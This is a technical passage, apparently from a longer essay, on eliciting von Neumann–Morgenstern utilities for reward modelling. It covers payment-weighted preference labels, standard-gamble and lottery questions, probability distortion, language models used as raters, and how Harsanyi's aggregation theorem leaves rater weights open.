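Whitfill and Slocum replaced grades with amounts of money. They hired five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers with experience labeling for language models, and collected judgements on over 25,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena and a dataset published by Anthropic. For each pair, the labeler chose the better response and entered the most they would be willing to pay to get it instead of the other. The labelers reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than a simple choice.

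In two randomly drawn examples, a full explanation of data structures was worth 6.34 more than a response consisting of an error code, and a more formal definition of the nuclear family was worth 0.13 more than a casual one.

Training then fits score differences directly to the payments by minimizing the average of

(r(better) − r(worse) − w)²,

where w is the payment. Unlike a margin, w is a finite target even if everyone agrees. Whitfill and Slocum also adapted direct preference optimization in this way and compared the result with the standard version. On held-out pairs, the payment-trained model's squared error in predicting payments was 56% lower. The payments are therefore not just noise, and ordinary comparisons do not already contain the same information. This test cannot show whether the payments measure utility, because it uses other payments as the standard.

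Their most informative experiment used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. A labeler chose between the answers to each prompt, stated a payment for each, and then said which model was better overall. Training on payments favoured the labeler's preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on choices alone. The published percentages imply that, of the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the labeler was indifferent in 12, payments gave the right answer in 32, and choices gave it in 4.

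This is relevant to VNM utilities because a VNM preference over policies also adds up gains across prompts. If payments predict which of two fixed models a labeler prefers, they provide at least a rough exchange rate between prompts. But a nonlinear transformation of the payments might predict those preferences equally well, and a labeler who compares two fixed sets of answers does not have to accept any risk. The same labelers gave both the payments and the preferences, so the experiment tests whether each person's answers are consistent. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several designs in a pilot and expanded this one after it looked promising.

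In a second experiment, an existing reward model replaced human labelers and provided exact score differences. Training on these differences gave a 50% higher average score than training on their signs alone, and it did better after 2,000 steps than the standard method did after 14,000. This is a best case for strength data, since the labels had no noise and the final test used the same kind of score.

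The third experiment used the human payments to train a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters.

| Measure | Choices only | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the response the labeler preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, for improvements in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, for improvements in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
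| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

One would expect this pattern if payments shift training from style to substance. However, the differences are small except for the one in style, and Whitfill and Slocum do not report margins of error for them. The results also depend heavily on the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model. In the first row, a weaker penalty gave 50% against 65%, and a stronger one gave 34% for both methods. The payment method did at least as well on the first three measures at every setting tested. The two methods were nearly equal on factual and academic benchmarks.

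### What the payments measure

Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough data, training on payments always selects the best available model. The proof assumes that payments equal differences in VNM utility, and three features of the study make that assumption doubtful.

No labeler paid anything, but Whitfill and Slocum cite evidence from experimental economics that stated and real payments are usually not very different. If labelers overstated every amount by the same factor, this would only change the unit of measurement. Uneven exaggeration would be harmful, for example if labelers overstated payments for medical safety because a low figure would look callous. Labelers also received bonuses for agreeing with each other, which gave them a reason to report what they thought others would pay.

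The proof also assumes that utility is linear in money, meaning that a person's utility is the value of the response plus the amount of money left. Dyer and Sarin identify a weaker form of this assumption as the main limitation of using payments to measure strength of preference. The weaker form requires the improvement from one response to another to be equally large however much money the person has. This is plausible when the payments are a few dollars, but a labeler who can spare only $20 might offer that amount both for preventing an injury and for preventing a death.

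Even if payments measure strength of preference perfectly, they do not reveal attitude to risk. Suppose our rater values A at $10, B at $6 and C at nothing, and her VNM utility is an increasing function f of this value plus her remaining money. She will pay up to $6 to replace C with B and up to $4 to replace B with A, because at those prices the total is unchanged. These amounts are the same whatever f is. If f is a straight line, B is at 0.6 in VNM utility. If f flattens as in the earlier formula, B is at 0.9. The proof assumes that f is a straight line, and therefore that the rater is risk neutral about money.

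The third problem comes from combining labelers. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's payments by their standard deviation, so that everyone's amounts have the same spread. They justify this on the grounds that a utility's unit is arbitrary, which is enough when only one person's preference matters. But with five labelers, dividing by different standard deviations changes how much each person's utility counts.

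Rescaling can also remove real differences between prompts. Only one labeler judged each pair in the training data. If one labeler had received mostly medical questions and another mostly jokes, dividing by each labeler's spread would make a typical medical correction count as much as a typical improvement to a joke. Random assignment would reduce this problem. On a small separate set of pairs that several labelers judged, they agreed only about 67% of the time. Some labels in the published dataset are in multiples of a reference improvement rather than in money.

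### Do VNM utilities measure welfare?

The gap between the two scales is also central to a long dispute over what Harsanyi's theorem proves. Harsanyi took it as support for utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize the sum of people's welfare. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the theorem adds up VNM utilities, and nothing in its premises makes these a measure of welfare. D'Aspremont and Mongin explain the critics' point that other numbers represent a person's preferences between lotteries just as well. For example, if every lottery's expected utility is positive, squaring them all gives different numbers but the same ranking.

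Suppose that strength of preference measures welfare, and that Ruth and Sam both have the flattening curve with k at 3.4. One outcome gives each of them a welfare of 0.5, and another gives Ruth 1 and Sam 0. The total welfare is 1 either way, so a utilitarian is indifferent. The sum of VNM utilities is about 1.69 for the equal outcome and 1 for the unequal one. A collective that gives both people equal weight in Harsanyi's sum therefore prefers the equal outcome, but only because Ruth and Sam dislike risk. If they were relatively risk seeking, like most of Smidts's farmers, the collective would prefer the unequal outcome.

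Harsanyi answered that careful preferences between lotteries should reflect only how much the outcomes matter to the person, so the two scales should agree. This is a claim about how people ought to choose, so bent curves like the farmers' do not refute it. But it needs a defence beyond the VNM axioms, since Ruth and Sam satisfy all of them.

D'Aspremont and Mongin give a different defence of using VNM utilities. They consider a collective that ranks outcomes only by the utilities people get from them. They prove that the ranking satisfies independence if and only if it is unchanged by multiplying everyone's utilities by the same positive number and adding a separate constant for each person. These changes don't affect whether Ruth gains more than Sam loses, so the collective can base its ranking on such comparisons. VNM utilities therefore have a definite use in collective choice, which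 an arbitrary rescaling would destroy. D'Aspremont and Mongin acknowledge that this property is necessary for meaningful comparisons of welfare but may not be sufficient. They conclude that the theorem is ethically no better or worse than other axiomatic arguments for utilitarianism.

Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Mongin, in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (2016), begin with an observer who ranks sure outcomes by total welfare. If this observer also satisfies Harsanyi's premises, the observer must rank the same outcomes by a weighted sum of VNM utilities. These two rankings conflict for Ruth's and Sam's curves, as the equal and unequal outcomes show. Given a sufficiently rich set of outcomes, the two rankings can agree only if each person's VNM utility is a straight-line function of welfare, in which case the weighted sum of VNM utilities is a sum of welfare.

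If people's curves do bend, an observer who adds up welfare must violate one of Harsanyi's premises, so a critic could use the theorem to argue against adding up welfare.

Hilary Greaves, in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism* (2017), questions whether there is a separate welfare scale that VNM utility could misrepresent. On her view, the word "well-being" never referred to one precise quantity, so the critics cannot complain that Harsanyi added up the wrong one. Whether this succeeds depends on how seriously we take people's judgements about strength of preference. A rater who can consistently divide the range from C to A into ten equal steps seems to have a second scale. But if she divides it differently each time, the critics may have nothing precise to appeal to.

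### What a margin adds

Neither view in this dispute justifies applying the theorem directly to margins or payments. If welfare is VNM utility, margins are indirect evidence about it, and developers still have to show that the evidence is accurate. If strength of preference measures welfare better, there may be a good moral case for adding up strengths, but it does not follow from Harsanyi's theorem.

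Strength data can still improve on choice frequencies. They can distinguish a misspelled word from a dangerous error when raters notice both every time, and help developers weigh one prompt against another. For our rater, they raise the value assigned to B from 0.5 to 0.6, closer to her VNM utility of 0.9. But for a relatively risk-seeking rater whose VNM utility for B is 0.4, the same change would move the value further from her utility.

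Developers could combine the two kinds of data by asking each rater a single well-chosen question about a lottery. If the exponential curve is right, the answer determines k for that rater, and the curve then converts all of the rater's strength judgements into VNM utilities. With k at 3.4, a response three steps up the ten-step ladder has a VNM utility of 0.66. Smidts's finding that an exponential curve fits better than a straight line is encouraging for this approach, but the correlation between years is low, so a value of k measured once may not describe the same rater later.

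## Asking raters to choose between lotteries

A VNM utility describes how a person chooses under risk, so the direct way to measure one is to offer the person risky choices. Decision analysts have done this for decades, mostly with money and health. Researchers can ask raters the same kind of question about a language model's responses, although people's answers often violate the axioms the method relies on.

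### The standard gamble

Suppose the rater has read responses A, B and C and must decide whether a user will receive B for certain, or A with probability p and C otherwise. The questioner varies p until the rater no longer prefers either option. Decision analysts call this the standard gamble.

As in the proof of the VNM theorem, A has a utility of 1 and C has a utility of 0, so B's utility is the value of p at which the rater is indifferent. The earlier rater with Bradley–Terry scores of 4, 2 and 0 is indifferent at 90%, which gives B a utility of 0.9. If she never made mistakes, a questioner could start at 50% and halve the remaining range after each answer, so seven questions would narrow B's utility to a range of less than 0.01.

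The same endpoints work for any other response between A and C. If a new response is better than A, the questioner can offer a choice between A for certain and a gamble that gives either the new response or C. For example, if the rater is indifferent when the gamble has an 80% chance of giving the new response, that response has a utility of 1.25.

A standard gamble about one prompt reveals nothing about how much that prompt matters compared with others, but a gamble over pairs of answers can. Take the earlier second prompt, where response E is better than F by an unknown amount g. The rater chooses between C and E for certain and a gamble that yields A and E with probability p, and otherwise C and F. According to the result in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that utilities add up across prompts, she is indifferent when

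g = p·(1 + g), so g = p / (1 − p).

If a rater is indifferent at 50%, replacing F with E is worth as much to them as replacing C with A, and if they are indifferent at 9%, it is worth about a tenth as much. Without using money, this question provides the exchange rate between prompts that ordinary comparisons lack.

### Why noise does less harm here

Real raters make mistakes, so a questioner has to look for the probability at which they choose each option half the time. Suppose the rater's chance of choosing the gamble is

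σ((p − 0.9)/s),

where s is the size of the noise. The table compares a careful rater, for whom s is 0.05, with a careless one, for whom s is 0.2.

| Chance of A in the gamble | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful rater chooses the gamble | 2% | 12% | 50% | 73% |
| Careless rater chooses the gamble | 27% | 38% | 50% | 56% |

Both raters split evenly at 90%. When they choose between A and B for certain, the careful rater picks A 88% of the time and the careless one 62%, which gives Bradley–Terry gaps of 2 and 0.5. Noise changes the size of that gap but doesn't move the even split. This holds even if the noise doesn't follow a logistic curve or varies in size between gambles, as long as an error is equally likely to favour either option. A noisier rater only has to answer more questions to give an equally precise estimate. With 20 questions close to the even split, the standard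 error for B's utility is about 0.02 for the careful rater and 0.09 for the careless one.

Lopsided errors move the point at which a rater's choices split evenly. If each rater picked B without paying attention on a tenth of the questions, the careful rater's choices would split evenly at 91% and the careless rater's at almost 95%. Errors in reading the responses can also be slightly lopsided. The rater with scores of 4, 2 and 0 misjudges the quality of each response before she weighs the gamble, and her choices split evenly at about 91%. Her Bradley–Terry scores imply 0.5, which is much further from her utility of 0.9.

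Another problem is that pooling raters gives roughly the median utility if each rater answers only one question and the questioner looks for the point where the group splits evenly. For three raters with utilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.95, the median is 0.9 but the average is 0.78. The sum in Harsanyi's theorem requires each person's utility, so the questioner must ask each person several questions.

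### Three other ways to ask

The standard gamble is a probability-equivalent method, because the rater's answer is a probability. In a certainty-equivalent method, the gamble stays fixed and the questioner looks for a sure outcome that the rater finds just as good. This is easy with money, because a rater can say that a coin flip between $100 and nothing is worth $40. With text, the questioner would have to find or write a response that the rater likes exactly as much as a coin flip between A and C.

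Trade-off methods use gambles on both sides of each comparison, as in the French experiment with economics students. They avoid errors from misjudged odds, but if the outcomes were text, the questioner would need a new, finely graded response for each equal step from C up to A.

In 1986 Mark McCord and Richard de Neufville proposed the lottery equivalent, a variant of the standard gamble with no sure option. To measure B's utility, the rater would compare a coin flip between B and C with a gamble that yields A with probability p and otherwise C. The rater is indifferent when p is half of B's utility, so a rater whose utility for B is 0.9 should answer 45%. Like the standard gamble, this method works with any fixed set of responses.

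If people maximized expected utility, all these methods would give the same answer.

### The certainty effect

In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published the best-known evidence that people do not always choose between lotteries as expected utility theory requires. They asked 95 people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% took the sure amount. They then divided both chances of winning by four, offering a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000, and 65% preferred the larger prize. If 4,000 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, the majority's first choice implies that the utility of 3,000 is above 0.8, and its second implies that it is below 0.8.

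Kahneman and Tversky called this the certainty effect, meaning that people give extra weight to an outcome that is certain. They also tested Allais's paradox, which follows the same pattern, using amounts close to 2,400 pounds. In one question 82% chose the certain amount, and in another 83% chose the riskier option, although the independence axiom implies that the two questions should have the same answer.

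Noise may explain part of this reversal. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so random errors have more influence on the second choice. If raters all had the same utilities and the same constant logistic noise, and 80% chose the sure amount in the first choice, noise alone would reduce that to 59% in the second. It could not produce the observed 35%, but a mixture of people with different utilities and different amounts of noise could come closer. In 2024 Christina McGranaghan and colleagues tested 900 people with questions designed to find their points of indifference instead of single choices. They found no systematic preference of the kind Kahneman and Tversky described, although the same participants showed the effect in ordinary choices. This suggests that a questioner should look for the point where choices split evenly, and not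 infer utilities from a few one-off gambles.

### Correcting for distorted probabilities

Many experiments have found that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Tversky and Kahneman described this in 1992 with the curve

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c).

For gains, they estimated c at 0.61 from 25 graduate students' choices about money. With this value, people give a 90% chance a weight of 0.71 and a 1% chance a weight of 0.055.

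This would have a large effect on the standard gamble. Imagine another rater who distorts probabilities according to this curve and whose utility for B, after correcting for the distortion, is 0.71. The methods would give different results:

| Method | The rater's answer | Utility of B if we assume expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | Indifferent at p = 90% | 0.90 |
| Lottery equivalent | Indifferent at p = 26.5% | 0.53 |
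| Trade-off | B is 71% of the way from C to A | 0.71 |

The lottery equivalent removes the sure option but not the distortion, so it errs in the opposite direction. A questioner who used only one of the first two methods would see no sign of a problem. Asking both questions is therefore an easy way to test the first premise of Harsanyi's theorem.

In 2001 Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed using such curves to correct people's answers. Their correction also allows for loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one values an equal gain. A rater offered B for certain may come to think of it as already hers. The gamble then offers an improvement to A at the risk of a drop to C, and in Tversky and Kahneman's estimates losses count 2.25 times as much as gains. For a rater who is indifferent at 90%, the corrected utility is

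0.71 / (0.71 + 2.25·0.17) = 0.65,

where 0.17 is the weight of a 10% chance of a loss. In their experiment, such corrections removed the discrepancy between the probability-equivalent and certainty-equivalent methods.

The correction is large and depends on how the rater sees the question. An answer of 90% could mean a utility of 0.90, 0.71 or 0.65. The curves come from typical answers about money, and raters may distort probabilities more or less when the outcomes are good or bad texts. To correct one rater's answers, a questioner would also need to measure that rater's distortion.

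### Estimating utility from many noisy choices

Instead of finding a point of indifference for each outcome, one can fit all the utilities at once to many different choices between lotteries. Chen and Liu's method in *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* does this for one person and sums of money. It assumes expected utility plus a Gumbel error of constant size, as described earlier, so the chance of choosing lottery W over lottery Y is

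P(W over Y) = σ((E[u(W)] − E[u(Y)]) / s).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with expected utilities in place of scores.

The data consist of K choices between lotteries whose prizes come from a list of N amounts. The unknowns are the utility of each amount and the noise s. They appear only as ratios, so we can write θ for the utility of an amount divided by s. For each choice, let d list how much more likely each amount is under the chosen lottery than under the rejected one. The log-likelihood is then

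−Σ log(1 + exp(−d·θ)),

where the sum runs over all K choices. This function is concave in θ, and Chen and Liu's restrictions on the shape of the utility function are linear in θ. Maximizing it is therefore a convex problem, in which any local optimum is also a global one. Setting the utility of the largest amount to 1 then separates the utilities from the noise.

The best fit sometimes has infinite noise, which makes every choice a coin flip. Chen and Liu prove that this happens exactly when no permitted utility function gives the chosen lotteries a higher total expected utility than the rejected ones. When the noise is finite, the utilities of the N amounts are unique if N − 1 of the lists d are linearly independent. Repeating similar questions does not achieve this.

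For a fixed list of N amounts and well-chosen lotteries, the error after K choices shrinks in proportion to √(N/K), so halving it takes four times as many choices. Estimating the whole utility curve adds an error for the gaps between amounts, which shrinks in proportion to 1/N. For both errors to approach zero, the list of amounts must grow, but more slowly than the number of choices. Chen and Liu suggest asking questions in rounds and adding one new amount each round, so the total number of questions grows with the square of the number of amounts.

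These results describe how quickly the error falls but not how large it is. The bound contains a factor of 2 + 2·exp(2c), where c is the largest permitted value of 1/s. The simulations set c to 100, which makes this factor about 10⁸⁷.

### What the simulations found

Chen and Liu tested the method on a simulated person with an exponential utility for amounts up to $100,000. The utility was concave, meaning that it flattened as the amount grew. Each lottery had up to three randomly chosen prizes. Estimating the noise along with the utilities worked better than fixing it at a wrong value. When they fixed s at 1 or 100 instead of its true value of 10, the error barely fell as they added choices. Requiring the estimated utility to be increasing and concave reduced the number of choices needed.

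They also compared sets of lotteries that met the condition for unique utilities with sets that did not. With 200 amounts and 1,000 choices, the largest error in θ averaged 0.154 for the sets that met it and 0.236 for the others. Both averages are larger than the whole range of true values of θ, which run from 0 to 0.1.

This is partly because the simulated person's answers are so noisy. With utilities between 0 and 1 and s at 10, this person picks the better of two lotteries at most 52.5% of the time, almost a coin flip. Real people do much better. If repeated answers are independent and equally reliable, the 75–85% consistency in risky choices mentioned earlier means that people choose the option they prefer 85–92% of the time. The simulations therefore show that the method converges under very heavy noise, but they give little indication of how many questions a real rater would have to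 answer.

Chen and Liu also prove that a portfolio chosen to maximize the estimated utility is robust to response error, meaning it also maximizes any chosen percentile of utility plus error. This follows from their assumption that the error has the same distribution for every lottery, so each portfolio's percentile is its utility plus the same constant.

### From money to text

Some of this method does not apply to text. More money is better, and $150 is between $100 and $200, so one can infer a lot about the utility of amounts in between from a few measured points. Responses have no such natural scale, so it makes no sense to require that utility flatten as a response increases, and one can't infer anything about a third response from the utilities of A and B alone. But Chen and Liu show that the problem stays convex without the shape restrictions, so the method would work for a short,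 fixed list of responses.

To generalize to new responses, developers could train a reward model with the same formula. If a rater prefers B to a gamble with chance p of A, the loss would be

−log σ(r(B) − p·r(A) − (1 − p)·r(C)).

An ordinary comparison is a lottery question in which p is 0 or 1, so developers could add lottery questions to existing datasets without changing the rest of the training.

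The formula alone doesn't guarantee VNM utilities, though. Comparisons of A with B and of B with C meet the condition for a unique fit even for the rater with scores of 4, 2 and 0, whose choices violate Chen and Liu's assumption about noise. Only her answers about lotteries would reveal the problem, so a developer should fit those answers separately from the other comparisons before combining the two.

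Raters rarely face such questions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists ten examples of feedback types, including comparisons, rankings, corrections, numerical scores and comments in natural language, but none involves choosing between lotteries with stated chances. Whitfill and Slocum define a developer's preferences over lotteries of responses, but their labelers compared and priced only individual responses. Published studies in which raters chose between lotteries over a language model's responses are hard to find, so there is no good evidence of how consistent their answers would be.

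### Plans that sometimes delete data

Lotteries are more natural for an AI agent that acts on a computer than for a chatbot, because the same plan can turn out well or badly. They may seem artificial for a chatbot, whose user sees one response. Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up a folder. The quick plan finishes in a minute 99% of the time, but 1% of the time it deletes data that the user needs. The careful plan makes a backup first, takes ten minutes and always works. Let A be a quick success, with a utility of 1, B a slow success, and C the loss of the data, with a utility of 0. The user would accept at most a 0.1% risk of C to save the time, so B has a utility of 0.999. The quick plan has an expected utility of 0.99, so the user prefers the careful plan.

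Developers could show a rater one completed run of each plan. In 99% of cases the quick plan succeeds, and the rater prefers it because it took less time. A reward model given the plans but not their results would learn from these choices to score the quick plan 4.6 points higher. Even a hundred runs of the quick plan have a 37% chance of containing no deletion, and raters would then never see the reason to avoid it.

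A reward model that scores the results could do better, because training would average its scores over all the runs, including the bad ones. This works if the scores are VNM utilities, but it can fail with Bradley–Terry scores. Suppose raters choose A over B 88% of the time and B over C 99.9% of the time. A then scores 2 points more than B, and B scores 6.9 points more than C. On average, the quick plan scores 1.9 points more than the careful one. The careful plan would have the higher average only if B were more than 198 points above C. The Bradley–Terry formula would produce a gap that large only if raters chose the deletion (C) over B about once in 10⁸⁶ comparisons.

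Alternatively, raters could compare the plans themselves, with the 1% risk stated. Luck then doesn't affect their judgement, but how they weigh small probabilities does. On Tversky and Kahneman's curve, a 1% chance of C lowers the value of the quick plan as much as a 9% chance would if raters didn't distort probabilities. This error is on the side of caution, but it would also make raters reject risks they would accept on reflection. Raters also have to believe the stated figure, and those with their own view of the risk may judge the plan by that instead.

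Developers could avoid some of these problems by dividing the work. Raters would provide utilities for the possible results, and repeated test runs would provide the probabilities. To measure B's utility without asking about a 0.1% risk, the questioner could use an intermediate result, such as losing an hour of work. If the user would accept a 1% chance of losing all the data to avoid losing the hour, the lost hour has a utility of 0.99. If the user would also accept a 10% chance of losing the hour to finish quickly, B has a utility of

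0.9·1 + 0.1·0.99 = 0.999.

Chaining questions in this way keeps the probabilities moderate, although an error in one answer carries over to the next.

### Do raters judge the result or the decision?

Even without stated probabilities, raters may not judge a run by its result alone. In research on teaching agents from human comparisons, raters often compare segments, or short stretches of an agent's behaviour. Researchers usually assume that raters compare partial returns, the total reward collected within each segment. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proposes that they instead compare regret, meaning how far an agent's choices fall short of the best available ones. Both models use the logistic formula, applied to the difference in either partial return or regret.

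*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) illustrates the distinction with a task in which each step has a reward of −1. Two segments of two steps both have a return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose each equally often. If one segment makes more progress towards the goal, it has less regret, so the regret model predicts that people will prefer it.

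For the agent with the folder, a lucky run of the quick plan returns 1, more than the careful plan's 0.999. But if we calculate regret from the returns expected when the agent acted, the quick plan's regret is 0.009 whether or not the data survive. A rater who compares regret this way would mark down the quick plan even after it succeeded, as an experienced engineer might.

The human evidence favours regret, but it doesn't test this case. The original data came from a deterministic task, where the same action always has the same result, so no decision could succeed by luck. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), regret and a related measure, the change in expected return, fit a dataset of human preferences better than partial return did. The paper also tries the opposite approach, influencing raters so that their answers match the model developers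 use. Developers of agents could do the same by telling raters whether to judge the result or the plan.

If raters compare regret and developers treat the answers as comparisons of return, the reward model learns how good each action is relative to the best available action. The best action then scores 0 in every situation, including one where all the options are terrible. These scores can help an agent choose within a situation, but they are not VNM utilities for outcomes, because they do not reflect how good or bad the situation itself is. Averaging the scores over situations would therefore miss differences in how good the situations are.

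### Choosing a risk attitude for the raters

Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, build caution into training without asking raters about risk. They start from a method in which two policies compete, and each is trained to produce responses that people prefer to the other's. They replace the usual objective, the average chance of winning, with a convex risk measure, a tool from finance that gives more weight to bad results. One such measure averages only the worst few percent of cases. In their experiments, the new method improved results on safety with no statistically significant loss in how often people preferred its responses.

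In the main version of the method, the risk measure applies to the responses that the other policy might produce, so a response scores well if it rarely loses badly to any of them. But the objective still takes an ordinary average over the policy's own responses. If a policy produces a disastrous response 1% of the time, that response gets only 1% of the weight, and its score cannot fall below that of a response that always loses. Using the chance of winning also means that losing because of a typo counts the same as losing because of deleted data.

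The developer chooses the risk measure, so it is not evidence of how cautious any rater is. It may also conflict with the VNM axioms. For example, averaging only the worst cases generally violates the independence axiom. The entropic risk measure, which Horwitz and colleagues mention in connection with related work, satisfies independence because it ranks lotteries by expected exponential utility. Bell and Raiffa recommended this utility curve, so a developer could set its steepness from raters' answers to standard gambles instead of picking a value.

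### Language models as raters

Developers often use language models in place of human raters, and it is easy to ask a model thousands of questions about lotteries. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tests whether the answers are consistent with expected utility. It fits utilities to a model's pairwise choices over outcomes and lotteries, assuming normally distributed errors as in Thurstone's model. It then compares each lottery's fitted utility with the average utility of its outcomes. The mean difference between the two shrinks as models get larger. The same holds for implicit lotteries, such as the result of an upcoming election, where the model has to work out the probabilities itself.

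Human preference data need this kind of test. If the utility of a lottery matches the average of its outcomes' utilities, then the assumed shape of the noise has produced utilities close to VNM utilities. But the result shows only a trend towards a match, and only for the preferences of language models. Large models were also trained on many explanations of expected value, so their choices may follow the rule more strictly than those of human raters.

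Other tests check the axioms one at a time. The *STEER* (2024) benchmark includes questions on whether models rank lotteries transitively, calculate expected utility correctly and choose the option that maximizes it. Its calculation questions assume a linear utility, so a consistently risk-averse model could lose marks without violating any VNM axiom. The benchmark defines independence as a preference between two lotteries staying the same whatever other options are available. The VNM axiom requires the preference to stay the same when both lotteries are mixed with a third in the same proportion, so a model could pass one test and fail the other. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) sets out tests based on all four VNM axioms, with independence in its usual sense.

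Consistent choices between sure outcomes are weaker evidence than consistent choices between lotteries. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utilities fitted to some of the choices of seven language models on four topics predicted the rest with an average accuracy of 94% and a minimum of 88.9%. This shows that each model has a stable ranking, but a ranking does not determine VNM utilities, for models or for human raters.

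*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) avoids having to guess the shape of the noise. When a model must answer with a single token (a short unit of text), it assigns each option a number and chooses with probabilities that follow the logistic formula exactly. The researchers used these numbers to estimate each model's attitude to risk. They also trained one model to each of two known levels of risk aversion, and their method recovered both levels from choices the model had not seen in training. However, the numbers reflect each option as the model reads it, and the models' choices also depended on features of the questions that should not matter.

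The estimated attitudes to risk varied by nearly a factor of four between families of models. Suppose two model raters have exponential utilities, with k = 1 for the first and k = 4 for the second, and agree that B is halfway between C and A in strength of preference. The first would choose a gamble between A and C over B if the chance of A exceeded 62%, and the second only if it exceeded 88%. A developer who replaces one rater with the other could therefore reverse the ranking of a quick plan and a careful one, even if the two raters agree on every comparison between sure outcomes.

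## Why the theorem leaves the weights open

Even if developers asked every rater enough questions about lotteries to find that person's exact VNM utilities, they would still have to decide how much each rater counts. Harsanyi's theorem does not settle this, because any positive weights are consistent with its premises.

### Two raters and three collectives

We'll call the rater from several earlier examples Tess. Her utilities for A, B and C are 1, 0.9 and 0, and Sam's are 0, 0.6 and 1. The table shows the weighted sums of their utilities for three sets of weights.

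| Weights (Tess, Sam) | A | B | C | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | B |
| 10, 1 | 10 | 9.6 | 1 | A |
| 1, 10 | 1 | 6.9 | 10 | C |

All three collectives maximize expected utility and satisfy strong Pareto, so they agree whenever Tess and Sam agree. For example, both raters prefer B to a coin flip between A and C, and so does each collective. But Tess and Sam disagree about every pair of single responses, so the choice among A, B and C depends entirely on the weights. B is best if Tess's weight is between about 0.44 and 6 times Sam's.

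The weights also mean nothing until someone fixes the units, so "equal weights" doesn't yet describe a way of treating people equally. Under the VNM theorem, we can multiply Tess's utilities by 10, which gives 10, 9 and 0. With equal weights, A now has the highest total, and we would have to divide Tess's weight by 10 to get B again.

Perfect lottery data would not determine the weights, because Tess makes the same choices whether we write her utilities for A, B and C as 1, 0.9 and 0 or as 10, 9 and 0. A standard gamble compares one of her gains with another. More questions would place B more precisely between A and C, but they would never show whether Tess gains more than Sam loses when the outcome is A instead of C.

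One could measure the weights by questioning the collective instead. Suppose a developer who decides for both raters is indifferent between A for certain and a lottery with a 5/7 chance of B and a 2/7 chance of C. On the original scales, this developer gives Tess twice Sam's weight. The theorem likewise starts from a collective preference and derives weights that describe it. It gives no reason to think the developer's preference is fair.

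### One set of preferences at a time

Suppose Sam rereads B and his utility for it falls from 0.6 to 0.2. The theorem applies to his new preferences too, but it doesn't require the collective to keep the old weights. The collective could weight Tess and Sam equally before the change and give Tess ten times Sam's weight afterwards.

According to d'Aspremont and Mongin, one of Amartya Sen's main objections to using the theorem as a foundation for utilitarianism is that the weights can depend on people's utilities. A utilitarian adds up utilities with weights that don't depend on what those utilities are. If the weights change with the utilities, the formula is still a weighted sum, but the rule isn't utilitarian.

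D'Aspremont and Mongin respond by adding a neutrality condition. They keep people's preferences fixed but let the collective ranking depend on which VNM utilities represent those preferences. The condition requires the collective to rank options by their utility numbers alone. If there are enough options, and both the people and the collective satisfy the VNM axioms, then the same weights work for every choice of scale, and they are unique up to a common multiplier.

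If we rewrite Tess's utilities as 10, 9 and 0, a collective with equal weights must switch from B to A, although her preferences haven't changed. That makes sense only if the larger numbers mean that her gains are larger relative to Sam's. So the condition assumes comparable units, and someone still has to choose them.

### When several sets of weights fit

Even with fixed units, the weights may not be unique, and this can happen when no two people have identical utilities. If a third rater has utilities of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.5, the average of Tess's and Sam's, then weights of 1, 1 and 0 on Tess, Sam and the third rater give totals of 1, 1.5 and 1. Weights of 0, 0 and 2 give the same totals, so we can't tell from the collective's ranking whether the third rater has none of the weight or all of it.

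With three responses, any third rater creates some of this ambiguity. If we ignore the added constant, a utility for three responses has only two free numbers, so at most two raters' utilities can be independent. Considering many prompts together adds free numbers and may remove the ambiguity. The ambiguity never affects which response the collective chooses, but it makes it harder to say whether the collective treats everyone equally.

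### Anonymity needs a common unit

An obvious way to determine the weights is to require that it not matter who gets what. In d'Aspremont and Mongin's version of this requirement, called anonymity, an option that gives Tess 10 and Sam 0 is as good as one that gives Tess 0 and Sam 10. Only the unweighted sum satisfies anonymity, independence and a strict Pareto condition together.

Whether a plain sum of utilities is fair depends on the units used for each person's utility. Aouad and colleagues summarize Harsanyi's theorem with an extra condition, that the collective treat users symmetrically, and conclude that it must add up their utilities. This condition doesn't settle the weights, because there are many ways to scale utilities that apply the same rule to everyone. If we stretch each rater's scale so that the worst response is at 0 and the best at 1, Tess's and Sam's weights are equal.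 If we instead make the gap between each rater's best and second-best responses equal to 1, Tess gets four times Sam's weight.

### The impartial observer

Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal treatment, first published in 1953. He imagined an observer who has to choose for society without knowing which member they will become. The observer has an equal chance of becoming anyone, and would take on everything about that person, including their tastes. Harsanyi argued that a rational observer would choose the option with the highest average utility.

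To make this choice, the observer needs what philosophers call extended preferences, which compare being one person in one situation with being another person in another. An example is a preference for being Tess with A over being Sam with C. Harsanyi also assumed that an observer who imagines being Tess accepts Tess's own preferences between lotteries. The observer's utility for being person i with response x must then have the form

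V(i, x) = aᵢ·uᵢ(x) + bᵢ, with aᵢ > 0,

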